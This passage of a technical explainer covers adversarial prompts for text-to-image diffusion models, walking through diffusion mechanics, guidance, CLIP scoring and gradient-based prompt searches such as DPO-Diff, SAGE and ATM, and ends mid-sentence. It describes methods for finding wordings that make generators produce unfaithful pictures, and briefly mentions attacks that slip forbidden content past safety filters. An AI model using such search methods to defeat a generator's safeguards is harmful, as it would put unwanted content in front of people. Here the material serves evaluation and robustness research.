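# Finding the Weaknesses of Text-to-Image Models with Gradient-Based Adversarial Prompts

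## What is an adversarial prompt for an image generator?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 or Midjourney, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. The picture's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the prompt asks for, and this can change a lot with the wording. An *adversarial prompt* is a wording, usually found by automatic search, that makes the picture unfaithful to the request. Researchers look for such prompts to learn where and why a generator fails.

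*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompt "A photo of a cat and fish" typically produces good pictures, but when "fighting" replaces "and", 97% of the pictures contain no cat. The new prompt is easy to read and still clearly specifies a cat. The same happens with a cat "tracking" a bear (no cat in 96% of the pictures) and, less often, with a cat "chasing" a dog (66%).

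### From words to picture

Stable Diffusion could drop the cat at more than one stage of turning the sentence into a picture. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the system into three main parts, which are a text encoder, a denoising network, and an autoencoder that converts pictures to a compressed form and back.

The tokeniser runs before any of these. It cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The encoder in Stable Diffusion accepts at most 77 tokens. Each number is the index of a row in a large table, and that row is the token embedding, a vector that represents the token. At this point "bat" has the same vector whether the rest of the prompt is about caves or baseball.

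The text encoder takes the whole sequence and produces a new vector for each token, shaped by other words in the prompt. This is the first step where the relation between "cat", "fighting" and "fish" can get muddled. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 use a CLIP encoder, one of a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures. Other generators use T5, a language model trained on text alone. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, has two text encoders and a denoising network three times as large as in earlier versions (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*).

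The program starts each picture from an array of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution and set by the seed. A different seed gives a different picture for the same prompt, and sometimes a picture of the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues took five objects that their search had identified as brittle and prompted for each with just "A photo of a" and the object's name. The share of irrelevant pictures was 2.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 50.5% for GLIDE, an older model. One bad picture therefore proves very little about a prompt, and the 97% in the cat example is a rate over many seeds.

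This array is much smaller than the finished picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, moved the diffusion process from pixels into the autoencoder's compressed space, because training a powerful model on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days.

Then comes the denoising. During training, the program takes the compressed form of a real picture, $x_0$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

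$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step $T$. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy mixture, the step number and the text vectors. To make a new picture, the program reverses the process of adding noise. It starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. Early diffusion models needed around 1,000 of these steps. Later samplers skip most of them, with some loss of quality (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*). *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the search method DPO-Diff, uses 50 steps.

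The text enters at each of those steps through cross-attention layers, which compute a score for how strongly each token influences each patch of the picture. Plotting these scores over the picture gives a heat map for each word, and *A-STAR* (2023) shows maps for "cat" and "bird" that highlight the right animals. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the result into a full-size picture.

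### Guidance and negative prompts

How strongly the text steers the picture depends on a further trick, classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step the program makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty string, and exaggerates the difference between them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, gave the rule:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

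Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)$ is the noise prediction with the text vectors $c$, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$ is the prediction with no text, and $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w = 0$ the second term drops out. A larger $w$ gives better individual pictures but less variety among them. One network can make both predictions because training randomly drops the caption some of the time. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) still presents the scheme in the same way.

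Many authors write the rule differently. In *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) it reads:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

The two are the same when $s = 1 + w$, so it helps to check which one each paper uses before comparing their settings. Stable Diffusion's default scale is 7.5. If this is $s$, the result is 7.5 times the prediction with the text minus 6.5 times the prediction without it.

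The name "classifier-free" contrasts with an older method, in which a separate image classifier pushed the half-finished picture towards the requested class. Ho and Salimans disliked the extra training this needed. They also worried about the older method's good scores on classifier-based tests. Pushing a picture along a classifier's gradient is also how people fool classifiers, so those scores might have come partly from fooling the classifiers used in the tests, a risk whenever one network grades another.

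A negative prompt enters through the second term. The empty string is only a default, and a user can put real text there instead. With $p_+$ for the ordinary prompt and $p_-$ for the negative one, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, write:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c(p_+)) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c(p_-))$$

The minus sign steers the picture away from whatever $p_-$ describes. But the two predictions meet only in the subtraction, so the negative text has nothing to cancel until the positive text has begun to produce an object. Ban and colleagues observed this in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps. The heat map for "glasses" settled on the woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. Over ten pairs of prompts and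 ten seeds, the influence of negative nouns peaked around step 5, while that of negative adjectives levelled off around step 10. Using "glasses" as a negative prompt in only the first three steps even added glasses to a picture that otherwise had none.

### Scoring a picture

People can judge by looking whether an image is faithful to its prompt, but an automated search requires a numerical score, which is often computed with CLIP. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, trained to place matching captions and images near each other in a shared vector space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the text's vector.

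The scale takes some getting used to. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, generated ten pictures for each of 20 ordinary prompts and found an average similarity of 0.277, nowhere near 1. Wang and colleagues use a CLIP loss instead, where higher means a worse match. For vectors $x$ and $y$ of length 1 it is:

$$L = 2\left(\arcsin\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{2}\right)^2$$

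If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $x$ and $y$, then $\lVert x-y\rVert = 2\sin(\theta/2)$, and the loss is $\theta^2/2$. Wang and colleagues report losses between 0.75 and 0.85 for most inputs, which correspond to angles of roughly 70 to 75 degrees, so most of the useful information lies in a range about five degrees wide. CLIP also makes mistakes, so several of the studies have people check the pictures as well.

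Once a program has a score, it can compute the score's gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each number in the input increases slightly. The program can then adjust all the numbers at once in the direction that worsens the match fastest. Words can't be adjusted in small steps like this because nothing lies halfway between "and" and "fighting", so a gradient search over prompts needs a way to get back to real words.

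A gradient-based search needs the model's weights. This is called white-box access, and it helps explain why so much of this research uses Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. Black-box access means entering prompts and looking at the resulting images, as any customer of a commercial service does. The distinction isn't always clear. Zhuang and colleagues used the text encoder's weights but never ran the diffusion model during their search. They looked only for text whose CLIP vector was far from that of the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues classify this as white-box.

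### One name, four kinds of prompt

Wang and colleagues (Definition 4.1) define an adversarial prompt as a user's text that an attacker has changed slightly, so that the original text no longer describes the resulting picture.

The second condition rules out prompts that ask for a different picture. Changing "cat" to "dog" makes the picture stop matching the original request, but only because the generator did what the new prompt asked. Wang and colleagues therefore limit how far the new text may differ from the old while searching for the worst match between the picture and the original request. They asked ChatGPT for up to five substitutes for each word and rejected any candidate prompt whose similarity to the original, as measured by T5, was 0.9 or lower.

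In this strict sense, an adversarial prompt keeps the meaning of the request. Researchers use the term more loosely, for four different things.

**Meaning-preserving rewording** is the kind that fits the definition. DPO-Diff turned "A skillful tailor sewing a beautiful dress with intricate details" into "A skillful tailor tailoring a lovely attire with sophisticated elements". The result is clumsy English, but a person would still draw roughly the same scene. The method doesn't always preserve meaning, though. It also turned "A cinematic scene from Berlin" into "A cinematic shot from Metropolis", and few people would consider "Metropolis" a synonym for "Berlin".

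Some adversarial prompts **add or swap words** around the name of the wanted object but keep the name itself. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces ATM, a method that searches for such prompts. "A photo of a bat" produces the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produces a stick-like object, and the heat map for "bat" highlights the stick. A user who wanted the animal doesn't get it, but many people would also picture a baseball bat, so the image fits the new prompt fairly well. The failure is clearer with "a photo of a warthog and a traitor", which turned the warthog into a military chariot.

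One kind of adversarial prompt adds a **meaningless string** to the end of an otherwise normal prompt. Zhuang and colleagues limited the string to five characters. When they added one beginning with "E" to "A black bicycle against a brick wall", the resulting images looked little like a bicycle. Some showed robots, so the researchers suspected that "wall" and "E" were combining into the film title *WALL-E*. But adding only "E" or "WALLE" barely changed the CLIP similarity (0.297 and 0.291, against 0.293 for the original prompt), while the full string lowered it to 0.217, so the film title alone doesn't explain the effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) studies related changes, typos and look-alike characters, which usually leave the intended word recognizable to a person.

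**Free-standing natural prompts** don't start from a user's text. SAGE, the method of Liu and colleagues, begins with "A photo of a cat" and extends it word by word with suggestions from a language model. The finished prompt has to make sense to people, and the test is whether the image contains a cat. The example of the cat fighting fish belongs in this group. It falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition because "fighting" isn't a synonym of "and", but it's arguably the more useful find because somebody might really type it.

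These differences matter for reading the results. Each study counts success in its own way.

| Kind of prompt | Study | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving rewording | Wang and colleagues | People judge that the picture fails the original request; a change of meaning disqualifies the prompt | 44% success on Stable Diffusion 1 |
| Added or swapped words | Du and colleagues | A CLIP classifier no longer assigns the picture to the requested class | 91.1% for short prompts, 81.2% for long ones |
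| Meaningless string | Zhuang and colleagues | No threshold; average CLIP similarity falls | From 0.277 to 0.203 |
| Free-standing natural prompt | Liu and colleagues | More than 10% of the pictures made from the prompt fail | 59.8% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, checked by people |

On short prompts, Du and colleagues got a 79.2% success rate from random changes alone, because a prompt like "A photo of a bat" has so few words that almost any change can spoil it. The results therefore don't show that ATM is twice as good as DPO-Diff.

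The survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts these prompts another way, by whether the search changes characters, words or whole sentences. This is useful for describing an algorithm but reveals little about whether the prompt keeps the original request. The survey also separates untargeted attacks, which only need the picture to be wrong, from targeted ones, but "targeted" is another term that papers use inconsistently. In the survey, it means getting forbidden content past a safety filter, which is a different problem from unfaithful pictures. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024), it means erasing the requested object and making the model draw a specific different one instead.

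### Where the idea came from

The word "adversarial" comes from work on image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture's pixels could make a classifier give it the wrong label. Pixels are convenient for this because a program can change each one by any amount, however small.

People first tested image generators with prompts they wrote by hand. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson published a first set of tests that same month. Others followed with prompts that tested grammar, spatial relations and relations between objects. According to Liu and colleagues, this work mostly found one kind of failure, on prompts that combine several objects. That isn't surprising, since people writing tests by hand tend to try what they already suspect. Other work in 2022 studied nonsense words that DALL-E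 2 seemed to treat as meaningful.

Automated searches for adversarial prompts began to appear in 2023. Zhuang and colleagues mention one that needed 10,000 queries to the generator to find a single successful prompt, while their own method, from March 2023, didn't query the generator at all. They tried three ways of choosing the five characters, one of which followed gradients through the text encoder. ATM, SAGE and the study of typos appeared in June 2023, the targeted attacks in January 2024, and DPO-Diff at the ICML conference later that year.

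SAGE and DPO-Diff are both described as firsts, and both claims are somewhat too broad. Liu and colleagues call SAGE the first method to search automatically for prompts in readable language, but ATM came out in the same month with a term in its objective that rewards fluent text, so it is hard to say which was first. SAGE's claim to be the first to search the starting noise as well as the words looks safer. Wang and colleagues describe DPO-Diff as the first gradient-based framework for prompt optimisation in text-to-image diffusion models. But a year earlier, ATM had already passed a gradient from a classifier's output on the finished picture back to the choice of words, using the same mathematical device, the Gumbel-softmax. DPO-Diff's reference list does not include ATM, SAGE or the work of Zhuang and colleagues. Unlike those three, DPO-Diff searches automatically over negative prompts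 and uses one procedure both to repair prompts and to break them.

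## How can one objective both improve a prompt and break it?

DPO-Diff measures how well each image matches the user's original prompt, even when the image was generated from a different prompt. The same measure can therefore be used to improve the prompt, by searching for wording that gives a better match, or to break it, by searching for wording that gives a worse one.

Suppose $s_{user}$ is the user's text, $s$ is the text that the search is trying out, and $G(s)$ is the resulting picture. To improve a prompt, Wang and colleagues look for

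$$\min_{s\in S}\; L(G(s),\, s_{user})$$

The loss $L$ grows as the match between picture and request gets worse, and $S$ is the set of texts that the search may use. Any measure of the match could serve as $L$, and they chose the CLIP loss. To break a prompt, they put a minus sign in front of the loss and add a condition:

$$\min_{s\in S}\; -L(G(s),\, s_{user}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,\, s_{user}) \le \lambda$$

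Here $d$ is a distance in meaning between the two texts, and $\lambda$ is its upper limit.

Only the second problem needs this condition, because without it the search could change "cat" to "dog". When the aim is to improve the prompt, that change gets a bad score, so the search drops it. The improved prompt doesn't have to make sense, so a string of nonsense that reliably produced good cats would be a valid solution. This depends on the loss being accurate. If CLIP gives a good score to a picture with no cat in it, nothing else in the first formula corrects the mistake.

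In practice, the synonym lists and the T5 filter stand in for the condition.

### Synonyms for breaking, opposites for improving

In theory, $S$ contains every sentence up to a certain length, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the request. An attack has at most six options per word, the original and up to five synonyms from GPT-4. A ten-word prompt therefore has up to $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions. That's still too many to try one by one, so the search follows gradients first, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to recombine the most promising candidates.

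The same synonyms worked poorly for improving prompts, whereas rephrasing a request to a language model often helps a lot. Wang and colleagues suspect that the small text encoders in image generators are too weak to pick up subtle cues. That doesn't fully fit the attack's success, which depends on the same encoders reacting strongly to synonyms. Perhaps the encoders detect the change in wording but often represent its meaning incorrectly.

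To improve a prompt, DPO-Diff therefore keeps the user's text unchanged and searches for a negative prompt to go with it. GPT-4 supplies up to five opposites for each word that has any, and the search chooses among them and joins its choices with commas. The reasoning is that a picture of something big can safely exclude tiny things, and that steering away from "tiny" should make the subject look more clearly big. For "a very big building with a mounted clock", the negative prompt began with "mildly, tiny, detached", which are reasonable opposites of "very", "big" and "mounted".

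Other examples fit the theory less well. The negative prompt for "A woman that is standing next to a man" contained both "male" and "woman", and the one for "a brown dachshund with a black cat sitting in a canoe" contained "black" and "cat". Presumably GPT-4 offered "cat" as the opposite of "dachshund", which makes sense for the word alone but not in this prompt. Wang and colleagues present both as improved prompts, even though the negative text steers the generator away from things the user asked for. Many of the lists also include words such as "Blurry", "Cropped" and "Mutation", which aren't the opposite of anything in the request. They resemble the stock phrases people put in negative prompts by hand to get a better-looking picture.

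### Trying both sets without a search

Wang and colleagues also tested the two sets of words without any optimisation. They drew 100 random prompts from each set and averaged the CLIP loss of the resulting pictures. This test and several others used a sample of 30 requests, ten each from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users; COCO, a set of captioned photographs; and descriptions written by ChatGPT.

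| Source | Original prompt | Random synonyms | Random opposites as negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | 0.874 | 0.875 | 0.858 |
| COCO | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| ChatGPT | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.813 |

On average, random synonyms made almost no difference for two of the sources and slightly worsened results for the third. Random opposites helped a little for all three. These changes are small compared with the spread Wang and colleagues report around each average (0.01 to 0.03), so I wouldn't treat the gain of 0.003 on the ChatGPT prompts as meaningful.

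A search looks for the best synonym, and an average can't show how good that one is. But random synonyms tend to leave the match unchanged or make it worse, so synonyms evidently seldom improve it much. A deliberate search among them can ruin the match, as the full experiment below shows.

The evidence for using opposites as negative prompts is weaker, because the test compared them only with an empty negative prompt. Unrelated words, or the stock phrases about blur and cropping, might have worked as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative prompts may have more effect because the default is usually an empty string, which nobody has tuned.

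Later work gives some support to this idea. In *ReNeg*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used gradients to adjust the vectors that a negative prompt produces, instead of choosing words. They trained one set of vectors for all requests, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a score that predicts which pictures people prefer. On a standard set of 1,632 prompts, the average score rose from 25.67 to 29.16. Tailoring the vectors to each request raised it to 29.84, so more than four fifths of the gain came from vectors that didn't depend on the request. When Li and colleagues used these shared vectors as an ordinary prompt, the pictures had no clear subject, let alone an opposite one. However, the score measures appeal more than faithfulness, and they acknowledge that their pictures sometimes depart from the prompt, so opposites could still matter for getting the right objects into the picture.

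Wang and colleagues had also tried adjusting vectors directly, but couldn't get the search to converge even on toy examples, which they attributed to noisy gradients. Li and colleagues trained for 4,000 steps with 64 prompts at a time, which may have averaged out much of that noise.

Timing also complicates the use of negative prompts. DPO-Diff applies its negative prompt from the first denoising step, but Ban and colleagues warn that using one too early can distort the structure of the picture. They had more success introducing it partway through. *SIDiffAgent* (2026) describes a system that revises the ordinary prompt and a negative prompt together for each picture, without further training the generator.

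### The results in both directions

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and collected 600 prompts, 100 from each of the three sources for each task. They selected prompts by CLIP loss so that the improvement task would start with bad pictures and the attack with good ones. Prompts for improvement needed a loss above 0.85, or above 0.82 if ChatGPT had written them, because its prompts tended to match their images better from the start. Prompts for the attack needed a loss below 0.8. Every method used the same two seeds for each prompt.

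The second measure in the table is HPSv2, a version of CLIP retrained to predict human preferences. Its scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The cosines are converted from the average losses.

| Task | Source | CLIP loss | Approximate cosine | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | DiffusionDB | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.33 → 0.26 | 75.28 → 40.52 |
| Breaking | COCO | 0.77 → 0.94 | 0.32 → 0.20 | 75.28 → 45.85 |
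| Breaking | ChatGPT | 0.77 → 0.95 | 0.32 → 0.19 | 73.57 → 39.73 |
| Improving | DiffusionDB | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 48.81 → 62.37 |
| Improving | COCO | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 50.33 → 61.26 |
| Improving | ChatGPT | 0.84 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 53.36 → 67.71 |

The angle behind each cosine is $\theta = \sqrt{2L}$, in radians. For the attack on COCO captions, a loss of 0.77 gives an angle of about 71 degrees and a cosine of 0.32, while a loss of 0.94 gives about 79 degrees and a cosine of 0.20. This difference of eight degrees is larger than the range of about five degrees that most pictures fall within.

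Breaking prompts had a much larger effect than improving them. The attacks raised the loss by 0.10 to 0.18, while the repairs lowered it by only 0.05 or 0.06. The two tasks used different prompts and different sets of words, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the random test. The repaired prompts still had a higher loss than the prompts that were good to begin with. On COCO, the repairs ended at 0.82, while the captions chosen for the attack started at 0.77.

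The selection of prompts probably exaggerates the attack's effect somewhat. A prompt's loss can fall below 0.8 partly because of a lucky seed, and new pictures from the same prompt would then tend to have higher losses even without an attack. The random test hints at the same effect in the other direction. Its ten ChatGPT prompts had an average loss of 0.816 with their original wording, although prompts from that source needed a loss above 0.82 to qualify for improvement. If the ten came from that group, as their high losses suggest, their losses had drifted back towards normal with no change of wording. An attack with random synonyms on the same 300 prompts would show how much of the damage comes from the search, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

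The HPSv2 results may also contain a mistake. The attack's starting scores for DiffusionDB and COCO are both 75.28, with the same spread of 8.54, although the two sets of prompts are unrelated. A copying error is more likely than a coincidence. It would change the size of the HPSv2 drop for one of the two sources but wouldn't affect the CLIP losses. Even if the scores are correct, HPSv2 isn't an independent check, because it's built on CLIP.

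### Promptist and a different idea of "better"

Wang and colleagues compared their repairs with those of Promptist, an earlier system that rewrites prompts automatically. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, built it from GPT-2, a small language model. They first trained the model to turn plain requests into the kind of prompt that experienced users write, with 90,000 examples from the website Lexica. Then they used reinforcement learning: the model rewrote a prompt, Stable Diffusion made pictures from it, and the model received a reward based on the result. Apart from a term that keeps the model close to its first round of training, the reward is

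$$R = \bigl[A(i_y) - A(i_x)\bigr] + \min\bigl(20\,C(x, i_y) - 5.6,\; 0\bigr)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the user's prompt, $i_x$ is a picture made from it, and $i_y$ is a picture made from the rewritten prompt. $A$ is a predicted beauty score, and $C$ is the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the *original* prompt.

The second part of the reward reaches its maximum of zero when the similarity is 0.28, so above that only beauty can raise the reward. A similarity below 0.28 lowers the reward, but a higher beauty score can make up for the loss. On prompts from DiffusionDB, Promptist raised the average beauty score from 5.47 to 6.26 while the similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Going by those averages, the added beauty raised the reward by 0.79 and the poorer match lowered it by 0.4, for a net gain of 0.39.

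Its rewritten prompts look like what this reward would produce. For example, "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" kept its wording and gained style terms at the end, including "digital Art" and the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski. People who compared the pictures for Hao and colleagues generally preferred the ones from the rewritten prompts, but they were asked which pictures were more pleasing.

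So it's not surprising that Promptist didn't improve the CLIP loss in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Its averages were 0.88 on DiffusionDB, 0.87 on COCO and 0.85 on ChatGPT prompts, each the same as the original or 0.01 worse. This also suggests that DPO-Diff's repairs weren't only bad prompts drifting back to normal. If they were, Promptist's pictures should have shown some of the same drift.

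Five judges with no background in machine learning also compared the two systems. For each request, they counted how many key concepts from a list written by ChatGPT appeared in the pictures. DPO-Diff tied or beat Promptist in 79% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1 and 88% on SDXL.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the reverse comparison in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, scoring both systems by Promptist's reward. On COCO captions, the original prompts averaged -0.35, DPO-Diff -0.03 and Promptist 0.65. They found that DPO-Diff improved the CLIP scores but had little effect on beauty. Under this reward, a method that improves only the match between image and prompt can never score above zero. They also used only the evolutionary part of DPO-Diff, because they treated the reward as a black box with no gradients.

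The same experiment included a much simpler method, which added some of Promptist's most common endings to every prompt. It scored 0.75 on COCO, better than Promptist itself, and also did better on short descriptions written by ChatGPT (0.82 against 0.76). Promptist scored slightly higher on Lexica and DiffusionDB. Much of what Promptist learned seems to be a few stock phrases.

Once trained, Promptist is faster than DPO-Diff because it rewrites a prompt without generating any pictures, whereas DPO-Diff has to run a new search for every request. But DPO-Diff can switch from repairing prompts to breaking them by changing the sign of its objective, while Promptist would need new training. Wang and colleagues suggest using DPO-Diff's repaired prompts to train a system like Promptist.

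### What does the 44% success rate mean?

The judges also checked the attacks and found that 44% of those on Stable Diffusion 1 succeeded. An attack succeeded if its picture showed fewer of the key concepts than the picture from the original prompt. Ties counted as failures, and so did attacks that worked only because the new wording changed the prompt's meaning.

Excluding changes of meaning makes this a much better test than the CLIP loss alone. But the test is still looser than Wang and colleagues' definition of an adversarial prompt, which requires that the request no longer describes the picture. A picture of a tailor sewing a dress could lose the comparison just because it lacked the "intricate details".

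It's also unclear which attacks the judges saw. The appendix describes a need to "filter out 100 most broken prompts" for human evaluation, which in context must mean choosing those prompts, though "filter out" normally means removing. According to the appendix, this was needed because the automatic selection had let in some prompts whose pictures were faithful. That makes sense for repairs, since a faithful picture needs no repair, but an attack has to start from a faithful picture. The appendix lists several changes to the procedure for attacks, but choosing different prompts isn't one of them.

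The judges probably saw only the 100 attacks, out of 300, that appeared to do the most damage. If so, about 44 attacks succeeded and nobody judged the other 200. The success rate for all 300 would be about 15% if the unjudged attacks all failed, and it would probably be below 44% in any case, because those attacks looked less damaging. If the 100 prompts were split between the two tasks, the number of confirmed successes would be smaller.

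So the figure is good evidence that prompts with the same meaning can produce worse pictures, and that DPO-Diff can find a fair number of them. It doesn't show that the method breaks 44% of ordinary prompts, or even 44% of the prompts in the experiment. If the judges saw the worst cases, more than half of them still failed the test, either because the picture was no worse or because the meaning had changed. Wang and colleagues don't report how many failed for each reason.

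## How does a gradient get from the picture back to the text?

DPO-Diff changes the words of a prompt but scores the picture, which the model makes from the prompt in 50 denoising steps. To compute the gradient, the program has to work out how a small change in the text vectors would change the score, and the network uses those vectors at every step.

Suppose $f_t$ is the denoising step that turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$, and $c$ stands for the text vectors. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

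$$\frac{dL}{dc}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0}\,J_1J_2\cdots J_{t-1}\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial c},\qquad J_s=\frac{\partial f_s}{\partial x_s}$$

Each term of the sum covers the text's direct effect at one step, and the factors $J$ carry that effect through the remaining steps to the finished picture. The text's effect on the first denoising step, $t=50$, passes through 49 of these factors.

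Backpropagation, the standard way to compute such a gradient, starts at the picture and works backwards. It needs the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. For Stable Diffusion 1, which has 870 million parameters, Wang and colleagues put the memory needed at about 15 GB per step, or 750 GB for 50 steps. The running time also grows, to about 50 times that of a single training step. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) gives the same factor of 50 for a more recent type of model.

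The plain method needs 750 GB of memory, but there are ways to use less. Gradient checkpointing discards most of the intermediate results and recomputes them when it needs them, which takes longer. Liu and colleagues traced a gradient from the picture all the way to the starting noise on a single 80 GB card by using half-precision numbers and freezing the network's weights.

The long products of $J$ can make the gradient explode or vanish, even when memory is plentiful. If each step multiplied the gradient by 1.1, 49 steps would make it about 107 times larger. If each step multiplied it by 0.9, less than 1% would be left. Liu and colleagues ran into vanishing gradients. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, worry more about exploding gradients, though they note that the products can also shrink them. Either problem can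 appear within a few steps. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that an older method, DRaFT, became unstable when it backpropagated through more than five steps.

### The Shortcut Text Gradient

DPO-Diff avoids most of this by keeping only a small piece of the calculation. Wang and colleagues call the result the Shortcut Text Gradient, and it takes three operations:

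1. Start from noise and denoise as usual down to step $t$, without storing anything for the gradient.
2. Denoise for $K$ more steps, from $t$ to $t-K$, and store the intermediate results this time.
3. Estimate the finished picture directly from $x_{t-K}$, then decode the estimate and score it.

The program can't just decode $x_{t-K}$ and score the result, because $x_{t-K}$ is still very noisy and neither the decoder nor CLIP was trained to handle such noisy input.

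The estimate comes from the noising equation that the generator was trained with. With $s=t-K$, the equation and its rearrangement are

$$x_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_0=\frac{x_s-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}}$$

Putting the network's prediction $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the true noise gives

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_s-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}}$$

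Suppose one number in the compressed picture should end up as 2, the noise in it is 1, and $\bar\alpha_s=0.64$. The noisy value is then $0.8\times2+0.6\times1=2.2$. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate is $(2.2-0.6\times0.9)/0.8=2.075$, which is close to 2. At a much noisier step, with $\bar\alpha_s=0.0784$, the noisy value is $0.28\times2+0.96\times1=1.52$. The same prediction now gives an estimate of 2.34, an error more than four times as large. One-step estimates therefore get less accurate as the noise increases.

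Wang and colleagues point out that the formula is already part of ordinary denoising. An ordinary denoising step is mathematically the same as making this estimate and then using it to work out a slightly less noisy version of the current picture. The shortcut only makes the estimate.

The setting $K$ controls how much computation the method needs. With $t=T$ and $K=T$, the method becomes full backpropagation. With $K=1$, Wang and colleagues count only one backward pass through the denoising network, but the estimate also needs its own noise prediction at step $t-K$, and a program that passes gradients through that prediction too does two backward passes. They used $K=1$ throughout and describe this case as equivalent to ReFL, a 2023 method that adjusts a generator's weights instead of its prompt.

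Over the 20 rounds of the gradient search, $t$ rose from 15 to 25. During denoising, $t$ counts down from 50 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture), so the search began with gradients from a picture about 70% of the way through denoising and ended with gradients from one that was half done. Wang and colleagues call this schedule "coarse-to-fine", but by their own numbering it runs from fine to coarse, since the picture is coarser at 25 than at 15. Perhaps their code counts from the other end. It seems to matter little, because ranges of 20 to 30 and 10 to 40 gave similar results.

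They did need to avoid the two ends of denoising. They measured the average size of the gradient at each step, using 100 random draws of words, and found it much smaller near the start and smaller still near the finish. They attribute this to the picture being almost pure noise at the start and almost settled at the end, which sounds right as an explanation of size. They also conclude that gradients from the ends carry less information, but that doesn't follow from size alone, since a small gradient can still point in the right direction.

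The shortcut saves much more memory than time. The program still has to run the sampler to reach step $t$, which means 35 steps for $t=15$ and 25 steps for $t=25$, so each gradient takes at least half as long as making a whole picture. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* makes the same criticism of ReFL.

### What the shortcut gives up

The score is computed on $\hat x_0$, a picture the user never sees. Halfway through denoising, many different finished pictures are still possible, and $\hat x_0$, the network's best guess, is roughly their average, which tends to be blurry. In *LeapAlign*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid such estimates when they tune a generator, because their noise and artifacts can mislead the scoring model. They got better results by scoring the finished picture.

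In a search for adversarial prompts, a word might get a bad score because it blurs the estimate, even though the remaining steps would have produced a good picture. DPO-Diff is partly protected against this because its later evolutionary search scores finished pictures, so a misleading gradient is more likely to waste effort than to produce a false discovery.

The shortcut also drops nearly all the terms of the sum. With $K=1$ and $t$ between 15 and 25, it omits the text's direct effect during the first 25 steps, although the chosen words affect all 50 steps when the program makes the real picture. Liang and colleagues argue that the early steps largely fix the layout. If so, this gradient could show little or no effect from a word that keeps an object from forming at all in those steps.

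### SAGE takes the gradient closer to the picture

Liu and colleagues kept the finished picture as the thing to score and shortened the route back from it. For text, SAGE takes the gradient at step 5, where only the last few denoising steps separate it from the picture. It then updates a token embedding $\tau$ by the rule

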